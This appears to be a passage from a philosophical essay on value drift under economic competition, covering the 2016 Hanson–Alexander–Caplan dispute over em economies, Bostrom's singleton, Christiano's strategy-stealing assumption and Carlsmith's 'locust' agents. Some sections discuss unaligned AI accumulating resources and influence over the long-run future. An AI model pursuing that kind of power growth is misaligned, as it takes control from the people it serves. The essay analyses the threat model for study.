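Even a reliable score would show only the direction of change, not its cause. Hanson attributes recent trends to better communications and more education as well as wealth. In a separate theory, he thinks weak selection has let modern culture drift in ways that endanger it. The forager half of his comparison is also uncertain. One reader of the post asked how anybody knows that humans were egalitarian before twelve thousand years ago. At the Ice Age graves at Sungir, in Russia, mourners spent many hours grinding ochre for the dead, which may mean that some foragers had chiefs.

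### What has stayed the same

Some values appear almost everywhere. Oliver Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse (2019) searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral views on seven kinds of cooperation, including helping relatives, returning favours, being brave, respecting property and deferring to superiors. The moral judgements they found were almost always favourable. This is compatible with the changes Morris describes, because societies that all value deference and fairness can still disagree about which should take priority when they conflict.

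Inglehart and Welzel described the desire for autonomy as universal and argued that security allows it to take priority, so they likewise did not think that growth gives people entirely new desires. A woman who takes a dull, safe job during a famine and an interesting one twenty years later may have wanted both safety and interesting work all along. If much of the change in the surveys is like hers, that part isn't value drift, and her younger self could easily understand and accept it.

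Hanson has debated several critics about how much human values change, and the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrased the conversations in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Katja Grace, who studies AI, suggested that people's means change a great deal while core values, such as experiencing happiness, change much less. Hanson answered that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought an average ancient Greek would see much good in the present world once the shock wore off, and would reject slavery on reflection. In reply, Hanson listed what the Greek would miss, including the worship of his gods, deference to elders and respect for family lineage.

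They disagreed partly because a value can be described more or less abstractly. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson pointed out that someone might accept the loss of a song if people still liked hip hop, the loss of hip hop if they still liked music, and the loss of music if they still enjoyed something difficult that allowed for skill and expression. He could find no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace answered that people have a reason to preserve whatever they do value. That seems right, but people still have to work out what they value. It is true that human beings have always valued achievement, but this is not very reassuring, because the contented worker values it too.

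### From changing circumstances to changing minds

All this evidence concerns people whose basic desires nobody could redesign. Inglehart and Welzel's account depends on children feeling insecure when food is short and coming to want more choice when it isn't. Hanson's account of a return to forager ways depends on inherited inclinations that survived ten thousand years of farming. Even in Morris's theory, societies had to compete using human beings, whom they could train but not redesign. A nineteenth-century mill owner might have preferred workers who never wanted an evening off, but he had to hire people who did want one and took it when they could afford to.

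The employer in Alexander's example doesn't face that limit. He can remove the desire that the mill owner could only frustrate, and then no amount of wealth will bring it back. The historical record is a poor guide to what happens next, just as tests of a drug at ten to forty milligrams are a poor guide to its effects at four thousand. We can't tell from it whether competition would favour the contented worker over a more rounded mind. Past growth gave people more leisure and made them care more about it, but that happened because they already had desires that work did not satisfy.

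History does show that people usually come to approve of the values their society rewards. If Morris is right, farmers approved of hierarchy for thousands of years, and most people now think they were wrong to. We should therefore expect the inhabitants of almost any lasting future to approve of it, whether or not it is good. An employer who can edit minds could produce that approval without waiting for a new generation to grow up.

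## 2016: the dispute over "The Age of Em"

In the economy Hanson describes in *The Age of Em*, employers would seldom need to edit minds to change what workers want, because they could find the few people who already want what a job requires and copy them. In May and June 2016, Hanson, Alexander and the economist Bryan Caplan argued in a series of blog posts about what such a future would be like and whether it would be good.

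In The Age of Em's *Introduction*, Hanson defines an em as a computer model of a particular human brain, built by scanning the brain and recording its cells and their connections, that processes signals in the same way as the original. A good enough model responds much as the original person would, so one could talk to it and persuade it to do useful work. Hanson guessed that ems would arrive within roughly a century, before any other machine that could replace human workers wholesale. Anders Sandberg, in aleph.se's *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, called the book's account a self-consistent scenario rather than a forecast. Hanson put the chance that events would turn out exactly as he described at much less than one in a thousand. But if his assumptions held, he expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30 per cent of the situations that might arise.

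### Why wages fall, and who gets copied

Suppose, for illustration, that a programmer's work is worth $400 a day to a firm, and the computer that runs her as an em costs $10 a day. Anyone with permission to copy her can rent a second computer, hire out the copy and keep $390 a day. As other people do the same, programmers become less scarce and firms pay them less. Copying stops being profitable only when the daily wage has fallen to about $10, the cost of running an em. Hanson expected this economy to double roughly every month, mainly because the em population would grow so fast.

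People could not stop this by refusing to take part, because copies of one willing programmer could fill every vacancy in the world. Hanson therefore thought that most ems would be copies of about a thousand people, all as able and driven as Olympic medallists or heads of state. They would work for at least half their waking hours, and he added, "They love their jobs." Biological humans could not compete with them for work but would live comfortably on their investments. The era might last only a year or two by the calendar, but it would seem like millennia to a typical em running at a thousand times human speed.

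The process needs no force. Most ems are copies made for a particular purpose, and they remember agreeing to it because the person they were copied from agreed. Anyone who would resent the purpose refuses, so no resentful copies are made. If an em becomes depressed or lovesick, its team may replace it with a version saved before the trouble began. For a short task, an em may split off a "spur", a copy that works for a few hours and then ends or retires to a much slower speed. Hanson thought ems would see this as a choice about what to remember rather than about whether to die. Alexander gave an example in his Slate Star Codex review. One em takes a holiday every day, and every morning its employer makes a thousand copies, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. Each copy remembers a life of constant holidays and works cheerfully, although at any moment 99.9 per cent of the firm's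 ems are at work.

In a critique for Econlib, Caplan doubted that employers would rely on goodwill and asked why they would not threaten ems with hunger, exhaustion or sudden death. Hanson had argued that employers in advanced industries hardly ever inflict pain today, so pain cannot be very useful. Caplan answered that a modern worker would quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit and feared execution, produced a bomb. In a further exchange, published by Caplan on Econlib (2016), Hanson said he had never claimed that no em would be a slave, only that we have no good reason to expect most ems to be slaves. He compared ems to the few hundred most productive people alive and asked who thinks torture would improve their work in the long run. Caplan thought it would if they could not leave.

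Caplan's objection that employers would threaten ems fits poorly with his prediction that they would copy humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Such people would hardly need threats, though fear might still make them work longer. If he is right about the threats, the em world has victims and almost any moral theory condemns it. The em world is hard to judge morally only if Hanson is right that willing workers would be enough.

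Hanson's typical em is less extreme than the contented worker. It has friends, may have lovers, and remembers plenty of recent leisure. To turn it into the contented worker, employers would have to keep selecting for narrower desires or start altering minds directly.

### Hanson's advice to readers

Hanson knew that many readers would dislike this world. He allowed that rejecting it might be true to the core values of those who wanted to fight it. But he advised them first to imagine the era as an ordinary em would experience it, and to learn what ems like about their lives, what they take pride in, and how they would criticize our own era.

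Hanson did not claim that ems would be wiser than we are. He thought new attitudes come less from moral progress than people believe, and more from adapting to new circumstances. He expected em society to be less democratic than ours, and ems to be more religious and closer in their values to subsistence farmers than to the modern rich, because their incomes would be so low.

His advice helps readers learn what em life is like. A reader who pictures a sweatshop will learn that the workers live in beautiful surroundings and are proud of their skill. The advice helps less in judging whether ems' values are good, because employers copied these people for liking the work, and would have found enthusiasts for almost any profitable way of life. But we can check some of an em's criticisms of our era by standards we already hold. If an em says that we let people go hungry while others spend fortunes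 on showing off, we can judge that criticism without considering how the em came to believe it.

### Alexander on approving the future in advance

Alexander's review was mostly admiring, but its discussion of values attacked an argument he found infuriating. In this argument, someone thinks her ancestors would have been wrong to disapprove of racial equality, secularism and open sexuality. She infers that she would also be wrong to disapprove of her descendants' values, so she approves of whatever they will come to value.

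The inference fails because she is judging past changes by the values they led to. Someone walking towards a village gets nearer to it with every mile, but once he has arrived, he can't conclude that another mile will bring him nearer still. People in any period could look back on the changes that produced their own values and see most as improvements.

Alexander tested the attitude with a science-fiction story he had read, set in an ordinary future of starships and alien confederations, except that rape was legal and people regarded opposition to it as ignorant bigotry. Readers were furious with the author for imagining this. Alexander concluded that people who say they accept any future values are usually thinking of values slightly more progressive than their own, and that they shout down anyone who describes values they would hate. He compared this to tolerating everybody except the people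 one dislikes. He gave Hanson credit for describing a future that might upset even people who claim to be relaxed about changing values, but was not sure whether Hanson deserved credit for staying calm about it himself.

The story is a good reply to someone who approves of every future value in advance. It does not refute the more careful view that any values are acceptable if they leave people happy and unharmed, because legal rape has victims. A world of happy ems has no victims, which is why Alexander conceded that utilitarian arguments favour it, though he did not think this settled the matter. *Brave New World* also offers low crime, plenty of food and full employment, and he thought the point of such novels was that people have "complicated values beyond material security". He then asked whether, at some point, one may simply defend "my provincial arbitrary values", whatever the sacrifice.

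### From ems to an economy without people

Alexander thought the age of em would be an early stage of something worse, which he called the Ascended Economy, an idea based on his own reading of the writer Nick Land. His example was a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in technology, its workers are supporting their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother uses the car to drive her child to football practice. The company then replaces each of them for sound commercial reasons. An algorithm designs the batteries, robots build them and another algorithm runs the business. Banks that lend only to increase their own value replace the shareholders, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other factories. If every company did this, the economy could keep growing, and might even spread to other planets, without anybody wanting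 it.

He saw ems as a stage in a gradual decline from the present to this outcome. Ems with leisure would be followed by ems without it, and then by ems whose employers had altered their minds by suppressing sexual desire and using the targeted stimulants and reward switches described earlier. He expected these techniques to improve rapidly because researchers could run controlled trials on thousands of copies of one person and restore any that died. He saw "almost no interesting difference" between the most altered ems and robots. He was not even sure what it would mean for these ems to be conscious, since they would do nothing interesting with their consciousness.

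This last step is too quick. A surgeon can think about nothing but a difficult operation for hours and still be as conscious as anyone. If an altered em is like her, things may still go well or badly for it, which is not true of the battery robots. Alexander may have good reason to say that the em's life is missing almost everything he values, but that judgement is about what the em experiences, so it assumes that the em experiences something.

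Many readers questioned the Ascended Economy, and Alexander qualified the idea in *Ascended Economy?* on Slate Star Codex. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones could sell to those companies, so every chain of sales should end with a human customer, and every chain of ownership with a human investor. An economy without people could still arise by accident. For example, a maker of mining robots might need only steel, and a steel company only mining robots, and the two could trade until they had filled the universe with both. Alexander did not know whether a whole economy could become closed in this way. He also worried about very long chains, in which each company slightly misses what the next one wants. Some traders had considered building floating platforms halfway between New York and London to exploit tiny delays in market signals, and he could not tell which human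 need this served. He did not expect the future to be like this, because he thought superintelligent machines would change everything before such an economy could develop.

When one of Caplan's readers asked what Hanson's ems would produce, Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for ems means things like computers, energy and cooling. They would work mainly to pay for their own existence. This economy serves trillions of individuals if existing is good for them, as peasant farming served peasants. Otherwise it serves hardly anyone except a few billion rich humans, even though no robot has replaced anybody. So Alexander cannot use his slope to show that the contented worker's life is worthless, because he has to assume that already to call the lower end of the slope pointless.

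Sandberg connected the Ascended Economy with Bostrom's earlier fear of futures in which whatever gives humanity its value disappears. This could happen without anyone dying, and an economist measuring output would not notice it.

### Hanson's reply

In the Overcoming Bias post *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander valued leisure so far above work that he could not see people who concentrate on their work as human, conscious or worth anything. Hanson found this ironic because Alexander had a demanding full-time job as a psychiatrist and still wrote long, careful essays, which made him the sort of person an em economy would want to copy, more or less as he was. Hanson wrote that most of the people we celebrate are workaholics, so he could not believe that most of us would find no value in ems like them.

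This is a good defence of the ems Hanson had in mind, but Alexander's complaint was about workers who could think only about the task in front of them, and Alexander is not such a worker. Admiration for workaholics also depends largely on what they work for. People admire a doctor who sits up all night with her patients, but would think it strange if she sat up with an empty bed. An em who drafts contracts so that other ems can keep drafting contracts is somewhere between these cases.

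Hanson's stronger argument was that employers would have no reason to create the workers Alexander feared. Breaks make people more productive, and the effect doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. A wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who attend only to immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, and love and sex can help them do so. Human mental traits exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so Hanson thought it made more sense to repair and repurpose them than to start again.

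In a passage that Alexander quoted, Hanson wrote that tiredness lowers mental performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute and that rest restores it at 1 per cent a minute. An hour's work therefore lowers performance by about 6 per cent and six minutes of rest restores it, so employers should give workers about a tenth of the day off. Alexander pointed out that a tired em doesn't have to recover. The employer of an em surgeon could let her sleep for one night, save a copy, and start that rested copy again whenever the working one got tired, so she would never need another night's sleep. This wouldn't suit a job in which the worker must remember the previous day, and Hanson had told another of Caplan's readers that in many jobs people learn over time about their customers, tools and suppliers. Breaks would probably survive in those jobs and disappear from many others.

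One of Hanson's readers also objected that if researchers found a change that let an em do the same work with 10 per cent less computing power, its copies could take over an entire industry. Hanson is right that most changes to a working brain would be harmful, but employers need only a few that help, and they can copy those without limit.

If ems kept love because it holds teams together, their love would be no less real, just as a mother's love is no less real for having evolved. But an em's employer might be able to remove love quickly once it stopped being useful, which evolution cannot do. Hanson's argument gives some reason to expect that many human traits would survive into the early em era. He claimed no more than that, offered no long-term assurances, and thought it quite reasonable to worry about what we would lose.

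### Caplan and the word "descendants"

Hanson told readers who saw no point in imagining the lives of their descendants to stop reading. Caplan replied that his descendants were biological humans, not ems. In a summary on Econlib (2016), he estimated that the book gave biological humans about 2 per cent of its space. He thought a writer who was really neutral about whether ems are people would have given biological humans half. Hanson answered that very little happens to them in the short period the book covers. Caplan found this bizarre, because in Hanson's account they become fabulously rich people of leisure almost overnight.

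Hanson and Caplan were both too confident about whether an em is anybody's descendant. An em remembers a human childhood, and it resembles the person it came from in temperament and memory far more than a grandchild would. But if most ems are copies of a thousand people, nearly every reader of the book would have few or no em descendants, so Caplan was right about most of Hanson's audience. Descent does not settle how much ems matter, since it would be terrible if a stranger's grandchildren suffered, even though they are not our descendants.

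On Econlib on 13 June 2016, Caplan asked Hanson to rate three possibilities on a scale from 0 for hell to 10 for paradise. Hanson gave 2 to the first, the present world, which he took to mean a future in which people never build any form of AI and eventually die out naturally. He gave 5 to a future that reaches the em stage, partly because it would have a decent chance of continuing further. He would lower this to 4.9 if biological humans died out a year later. On these ratings, reaching the em stage adds 3 points, thirty times the 0.1 points lost if biological humans die out a year into it.

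Caplan was appalled, and wrote on Econlib (2016) that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened and that an infinite population of ems would not make up for it. Hanson protested that 0.1 is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge. This fairly answers the charge that he was indifferent, because a small part of an enormous total can exceed every past disaster. It does not answer Caplan's main complaint, that no number of ems could outweigh the loss.

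Caplan's reason was partly his view of minds. He said that Hanson's lack of interest in biological humans would make sense if ems were literally conscious, but not otherwise. Hanson mocked him for caring only about creatures made of many atoms with eight protons, meaning oxygen, which is abundant in human bodies. The joke works only if an em has the experiences that the original brain would have had. Caplan and Hanson disagreed about whether it does, and neither economics nor ethics can settle that question.

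### Where they disagreed about facts

Hanson presented himself as an expert on facts rather than values, and in *My Questions For Bryan* on Overcoming Bias he asked critics to judge the book by its forecasts. Caplan put its accuracy at about the 20th percentile among comparable academics, because he thought everything depended on whom employers would copy. He argued that if they copied the most robot-like people and treated the copies as slaves, at least 90 per cent of the book's details would be wrong. Hanson replied that most of his forecasts, such as those about low wages, the size of cities and cheaper training, would hold whichever personalities dominated.

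He was probably right about those forecasts, but others matter more for judging the em world. Traffic congestion limits a city whether its inhabitants are poets or drudges, but whether it is a good city depends much more on which of them live there.

Caplan also accused Hanson of presenting the em world favourably and then, when challenged, claiming only to describe it. Hanson had told readers that near-subsistence wages were normal for almost every animal, and for almost every human until a few centuries ago. Caplan thought this would hardly comfort a middle-class parent whose child would earn such a wage, and Hanson answered that a fact can be worth remembering without being reassuring. In *Choices*, a late chapter of the book, Hanson did ask whether the em world would be good or bad, and said the answer depends on one's criteria.

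Caplan also calculated that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the risk over one human year would be about 40 per cent, because so many generations would pass in that time. (About a hundred generations would give this figure.) Hanson said that he had meant to offer a reasonable hope, not a guarantee.

Hanson and Alexander disagreed more about facts than the tone of their exchange suggests. If employers found that music, love and idle thought made ems more productive, Alexander would have much less to be horrified by, although he would still regret the loss of bodies and ordinary childbearing. If employers found that single-minded ems did better, Hanson would lose his main reply to Alexander, and nothing in that reply commits him to calling the result good. By contrast, Hanson and Caplan, both economists, could have agreed about everything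 the book predicts for wages and cities and still disagreed about the extinction of biological humans.

### What Alexander needed to concede

Alexander called his values "provincial and arbitrary" just after granting that utilitarian arguments favour the ems. The order suggests he thought that a value without utilitarian support has no support at all. That would be true only if happiness were the only thing anyone had reason to promote. Kahane's reply to the utilitarians also applies here. If the love of leisure is arbitrary because it evolved, then so is the belief that happiness is good.

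Alexander seems not to have accepted that principle anyway. Later in the review, he wrote that people could regard the Ascended Economy as morally neutral if its members had no conscious thought or if they lived in permanent artificial bliss. A utilitarian who counts pleasure would consider the bliss very good. Alexander rated it no better than unconsciousness, so he must have thought that pleasure is worth little without other things, and that a world could lose those things.

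By "arbitrary", Alexander could not have meant that nothing of worth would vanish if other values replaced his own, because he would then have had no reason to call an economy "utterly pointless". He also gave reasons for his view. He appealed to *Brave New World*, to the purposes of the people in the battery company and to his readers' reaction to a story, and he evidently expected readers to see what he saw. The only sense that fits the rest of the review is that his values were contingent in origin, since he knew that his own ancestors would have been horrified by them.

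His defence does not need even that admission, since a person can defend leisure because it is good without mentioning where her love of it came from. But the admission lets him answer someone who points out that his ancestors would have resisted the present in the same spirit. He can agree, and add that they too were products of their time. Berlin admired, and Rorty defended, this willingness to stand by a conviction while knowing it to be an accident of history.

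But if Alexander also gave up his claim to have reasons, he would face the same difficulty as Rorty, because a slaveholder could defend his own provincial values in the same words. Alexander surely thinks the slaveholder should have lost. To say why, he has to claim that there are better reasons to value love and idle thought than to value owning people, not merely that he values them. But the slaveholder also thought he had good reasons, and he was wrong. His mistake is a strong argument against promising "any sacrifice" for values one admits to having inherited.

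## Since 2016: whether competition removes human values or produces them

How much people would have to sacrifice to preserve the love of leisure depends on what threatens it. Alexander and Hanson both assumed that competition would decide which human traits lasted, but they disagreed about which ones would survive it. Bostrom had described the general problem in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), twelve years before the dispute over ems, and most arguments about competition and values are still about his model.

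### Bostrom's two kinds of agent

Bostrom imagined two kinds of future minds. Eudaemonic agents, named after the Greek word for flourishing, spend part of their time and wealth on things they value for their own sake, such as friendship, humour and art. The others put everything into acquiring resources and making more minds like themselves. They grow faster because they invest more, and eventually they own almost everything without needing to attack anybody.

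He thought this could end in a world where the survivors are conscious but only work, like the contented worker. It could also end with nobody conscious, if minds kept replacing parts of themselves with standard components that did each job more cheaply.

Bostrom suggested that many of these demanding habits evolved as displays. Someone who tells good jokes or dances well shows qualities that are hard to fake, and this attracts mates and allies. But a display is worth the effort only while there is no easier way to prove the same qualities, so minds that could let others inspect them directly would have no competitive reason to keep up such displays.

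His remedy was a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship. A singleton could change which ways of life succeed, for instance by subsidising minds that devote resources to flourishing and taxing those that don't. Bostrom argued that under some conditions only a singleton would work, because any smaller group that restrained itself would be outcompeted by everyone outside it.

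Alexander named the process Moloch in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), after the demon in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. In one of his examples, rats on an island have plenty to eat and make art in their spare time. They breed until food runs short. A sect that gives up art to look for food then loses fewer of its young than the other rats, and after enough generations no rat makes art.

Alexander asked why our world is not already like this, and found four restraints. Resources sometimes outrun population for a while, as when a dead whale sinks to the seabed and feeds whatever finds it. Bodies have limits, so a slave owner who never lets his slaves sleep gets less work out of them. Firms and politicians compete partly by giving customers and voters what they want. People can also agree on rules and enforce them. He expected technology to weaken most of these restraints. A coffee plantation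 has to offer wages that its pickers will accept, but only until somebody builds a robot that picks coffee. Like Bostrom, he wanted a single power in charge, and he hoped it would be a superhuman mind that shared human values and tended the world as a gardener tends a garden.

An online reply, *slaying alexanders moloch*, objected that Alexander seemed to assume people were completely selfish, and argued that niceness could triumph if they were only 95 per cent selfish. This is plausible where everyone would gain from an agreement but each person is tempted to break it. It doesn't apply to Alexander's rats, because those who gave up art were no more selfish than the artists and may have done it for their children.

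Land viewed the same process very differently. He used the name "Gnon", the reversed initials of "Nature or Nature's God", for whatever determines what survives. In a line from 2013 reproduced in *rationalist gods*, he wrote that "Gnon is no less than reality, whatever else is believed." On this view, the losers have nobody to appeal to, and what wins needs no further justification.

But who has won depends on when one looks. Cancer cells outcompete their neighbours until the patient dies, and then they die too. During a contest, nobody can use the principle that the winner is right to decide which side to take. Land could answer that he is only predicting what will happen, but then he has given no reason to welcome it.

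### When a smaller share is a loss

Suppose two groups, the savers and the idlers, start with equal wealth and earn 5 per cent a year, compounded continuously. The savers reinvest all their returns. The idlers spend a tenth of theirs on leisure, so their wealth grows at 4.5 per cent. After *t* years the savers have e<sup>0.005*t*</sup> times as much as the idlers, and the idlers' share of total wealth is 1/(1 + e<sup>0.005*t*</sup>).

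| Years | Idlers' share of all wealth | Idlers' wealth, as a multiple of what they started with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 100 | 38% | 90 |
| 200 | 27% | 8,100 |
| 500 | 7.6% | 5.9 billion |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 35 billion billion |

The idlers have almost disappeared from the statistics, yet every year they have grown richer and spent more on leisure. If they wanted wealth for long lunches and trips to the sea, they have lost nothing. Somebody who cares about the total amount of leisure in the world should also be pleased, but not somebody who cares what most lives are like, because most now include almost no leisure.

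The idlers' share starts to matter to them when they want something in fixed supply. Growth can't add shoreline to a particular lake, and matter and energy are limited too, so nobody could multiply their physical possessions by 35 billion billion. The two groups would eventually bid against each other for a fixed stock. The idlers could buy over a quarter of it if that happened after 200 years, but less than a hundredth if it happened after 1,000.

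The idlers' share of wealth also matters if wealth buys power, because the savers could then rewrite the rules that protect the idlers' property. And the example assumes that the idlers have property. In the em economy, wages were only about what it cost to run a computer, so an idler with only her labour to sell would become poor in absolute terms.

Bostrom's remedy looks cheap in this example. While the groups are equally wealthy, a yearly levy of 0.25 per cent of the savers' wealth, paid to the idlers, would keep them equal, with both growing at 4.75 per cent. But somebody has to remain able and willing to collect the levy for as long as there are savers.

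### Copying the competitor's strategy

The idlers could also keep up without any levy if they reinvested everything for 1,000 years, as the savers do, and took their leisure afterwards. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) turns this idea into a general principle about unaligned AI, meaning machines that pursue aims their makers did not intend. The assumption is that whatever strategy such a machine uses to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use an analogous one and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, so that people can decide later what to do with it.

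The name comes from mathematics. In some games, an extra move on the board never hurts a player. The second player in such a game cannot have a strategy that guarantees a win, because the first player could make any move and then use that strategy herself.

Christiano illustrated the assumption with a world in which unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of resources and humans control 99 per cent. Jessica Taylor had argued that if the humans divide into 99 groups, each as good as the AI at acquiring influence, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much as the AI, so humans together would keep 99 per cent. If this is right, a mind that loves leisure has no built-in disadvantage, because it can compete as hard as any other and differ only in how it finally uses what it gains.

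Wei Dai, who discussed the post with Christiano, doubted that people could copy strategies they did not understand. He also pointed out that having equal influence later helps little if it is important to act early. Christiano had suggested that people who care less about the distant future would suffer a one-time loss of influence, which would not change the basic picture. Dai thought this too glib, since those people might wish on reflection that they had cared more, and the one-time loss could include much of what the universe had to offer. Christiano agreed that people might make serious mistakes, such as handing their resources to an AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

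The idlers' plan could also change what their descendants want. Nobody would take a holiday for 1,000 years, or about forty generations. Parents who admired reinvestment would raise children who admired it, and families that became idle early would fall behind. When the time came to spend the money, there might be no idle descendants left. Because human desires change over time, people can't copy a competitor's strategy as safely as a mind with fixed desires could.

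### Carlsmith on losses that only some regret

In *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk in San Francisco, Carlsmith examined how the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. He first distinguished labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When a mother hires a guard to protect her children while they sleep, the guard supplies the labour, her care directs it, and the children are what she values. Carlsmith thought that biological humans would eventually be far too inefficient to compete at almost any kind of work. Human values might survive this, because machines could earn and fight on people's behalf and bring back resources for them to use as they liked. He found this picture strange and open to many objections, but he used it to isolate a harder problem.

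His distinction also means that we need to ask what the contented worker's employer values, because the employer directs the work. If the employer is a family that spends its income on music and long dinners, human values still govern the economy even though nearly everyone in it wants only to work. If the employer is a company that nobody owns and that exists only to grow, as in Alexander's Ascended Economy, they don't. The worker's own life is equally narrow in both cases, so the distinction doesn't address objections to that narrowness.

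Carlsmith thought *Meditations on Moloch* did not adequately separate two kinds of loss. The first is a loss that all the parties want to avoid. In an arms race, for example, both countries would prefer smaller arsenals and more money for other things. They therefore have a reason to make an agreement, and he hoped better technology would help parties make agreements they could trust. The second kind has no such solution, because one of the parties does not mind the loss.

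His example was a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An agent obsessed with paperclips would want to keep galaxies to turn into paperclips, so it would agree with its competitors not to waste them. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, and nobody could persuade it not to, because burning galaxies is what it wants. A utilitarian who copied the locust's strategy would reach the next galaxy just as early but have no resources left to make anyone happy.

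Good agents might have more ordinary disadvantages. They may refuse to lie or steal. They may have frail human bodies to protect when their competitors do not. They may spend time and money making sure their children share their values, or considering whether their plans are cruel, and competitors who do neither will keep that time and money. The most effective political system might also be tyrannical. Carlsmith observed that the common reply, that liberal societies have done best, rests on about a hundred years of evidence about a very large range of possible arrangements.

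One listener objected that such handicaps could hurt bad agents as easily as good ones. Carlsmith accepted that he had picked his competitor from all possible value systems, which he called "a little cheat-sy", and that competition might never produce the one he feared. Another listener pointed out that no locusts exist yet and that the first ones will be only half-locusts. Carlsmith replied that competition would still push toward them, because anyone who comes to value power or growth for its own sake may gain an advantage.

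That pressure seems a more realistic danger than a fully formed locust. A manager who wants a bigger company so that she can retire early will eventually stop expanding it, but a manager who loves growth for its own sake will not. Boards looking for growth will tend to promote the second manager, even if every shareholder wants dividends to spend on something else.

### Whether a world of locusts would be worthless

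Carlsmith regretted the word "locust" because it implied a pest, and wondered about "power maximizer" instead. Such agents would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would be highly intelligent and would keep learning. If consciousness comes with any mind that can model itself and the world, they would be conscious too. He thought pleasure was less likely to survive, and suspected that competition would favour cooperation among the strong but not much kindness to the weak. Such a world might also be full of variety, like an ecosystem. He compared the question to how people feel about nature now, and some people do not feel very good about it.

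Someone who values leisure would take little comfort in intelligence and variety. People who object to the contented worker's life already know that the worker is intelligent, conscious and good at cooperating. But Carlsmith's survey does show that "competition removes human values" is too crude. Competition could remove some values and keep others, and people would disagree about how bad the result was because they rank the values differently.

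A listener also suggested that markets reward goodness, since sellers compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets respond to wants backed by money. Two unconscious machines, one collecting staples and the other paperclips, could trade successfully. That may please someone who thinks satisfying any preference is good, but anyone who wants conscious beings to exist has to ask whether those who share that wish will be able to pay for it.

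### The price of control

If minds with certain values would win the competition and nobody could bargain with them, others could protect themselves only by preventing those minds from arising or growing powerful. Carlsmith listed what this might require, including bans on creating certain minds and enforced limits on reproduction, settlement in space, technical progress and military power. He compared these measures to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

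People who call for more control usually imagine the version they would choose, but they might get a totalitarian one, or an incompetent one that protects insiders, as guilds and monopolies do, and ends experimentation. A controlling power might also lock in bad values permanently. Lewis's planners only had to shape the next generation, whereas a power that wanted to stop locusts would have to watch for them everywhere and indefinitely, including among its own officials, since selection also works inside governments. Carlsmith was not sure that anyone could do this, but he still concluded that the best futures would need a good deal of constraint on competition, at least against locusts.

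The same doubts apply to Bostrom's singleton. Alexander wrote that a monarch faces no competition because he has already won, and readers of his essay replied that monarchs constantly compete to keep the support of generals and officials. A ruler whose policy reduces growth for his supporters gives them a reason to replace him.

### Whether defence is easier than attack

Control on this scale is necessary only if locusts could take what belongs to others. A reader who responded to Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80 per cent likely that defence in space is easier than attack. Things in space are far apart and slow and costly to reach. Whoever arrives first could spend a small fraction of what they found on defending it, and an attacker would have to spend far more to take it away. On these odds, the reader estimated that leaving locusts entirely alone would lose about 20 per cent of the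 future's value. (This treats everything as lost in the cases where attack is easier, and nothing as lost where defence is.)

If defence took far fewer resources than attack, the idlers could keep what they have however small their share became. But even a large advantage for defenders may not last if the attackers' wealth keeps growing faster. After 1,000 years the savers have 148 times as much as the idlers. If they used all of it in an attack, and the idlers spent a tenth of their wealth on defence, each unit of defence would have to cancel nearly 1,500 units of attack. Savers who wanted wealth would have no reason to do this, since they would spend up to 148 times what they could capture. The idlers have more to fear from an attacker who is willing to lose wealth by attacking.

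The reader mentioned other exceptions. The most efficient structures in space may be easy to attack, and so take many resources to defend. Somebody might also be able to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. The reader put the chance that this is possible at around 40 per cent. Triggering it would win nobody any resources, so it could happen even if resources were easy to defend. Defence also protects only what people have already claimed, and those who stop to think may fall behind in a race to claim the rest.

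Another response was that easy defence would protect tyrants as well as the idlers. If the rulers of a distant settlement tortured its inhabitants, nobody could fight a just war to stop them. Easy defence therefore weakens the case for control as a way to prevent conquest, but not as a way to prevent cruelty.

### Millidge's case that competition made us kind

In a talk in December 2025, published the following month, the researcher Beren Millidge questioned whether intense competition destroys values at all. Hundreds of millions of years of it produced human beings, who love their friends and play with their children, so he thought there must be something wrong with a model in which competition removes such traits.

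Millidge's first evidence was the variety of plankton. A great many kinds exist, even though they compete fiercely for sunlight and food in water that is much the same everywhere, which might be expected to leave a single best kind. Energy spent on one ability is not available for another, which favours specialists. Also, as one type becomes common, others do well by evolving to eat, infect or avoid it, and its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and Millidge compared it to smaller powers forming a coalition against a large one.

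He then argued that many human values solve problems of cooperation. A group that works together can defeat individuals who don't, so selection favours affection and a readiness to reciprocate. Anger helps too, because it makes people punish cheats even when doing so harms their own interests. Many other mammals have similar traits. On his account, societies developed moral ideas such as honour and justice when they had to teach these habits to children and apply them among strangers. He thought a society of competing AIs might well invent similar ideas.

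Millidge was careful to say that this happens only under certain conditions:

- The agents have roughly equal power, so that no one of them can ignore all the others.
- They can gain by trading or working together.
- They meet repeatedly, and remember who cheated.
- They can communicate well enough to make agreements.
- Cheating is possible, so that they need values to discourage it.
- They cannot calculate the best action in every case, and so rely on general rules such as "do not steal".

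He was unsure that advanced AIs would meet them. Some might be vastly more powerful than others. If they could read one another's minds, they might cooperate perfectly without needing honesty as a virtue. If they could compute exactly when betrayal would benefit them, they would have no use for a rule against it. They might also merge, leaving no separate parties to be fair to each other. But better memories and longer lives would give them more to lose from a bad reputation, and he thought they might cooperate far more than people do.

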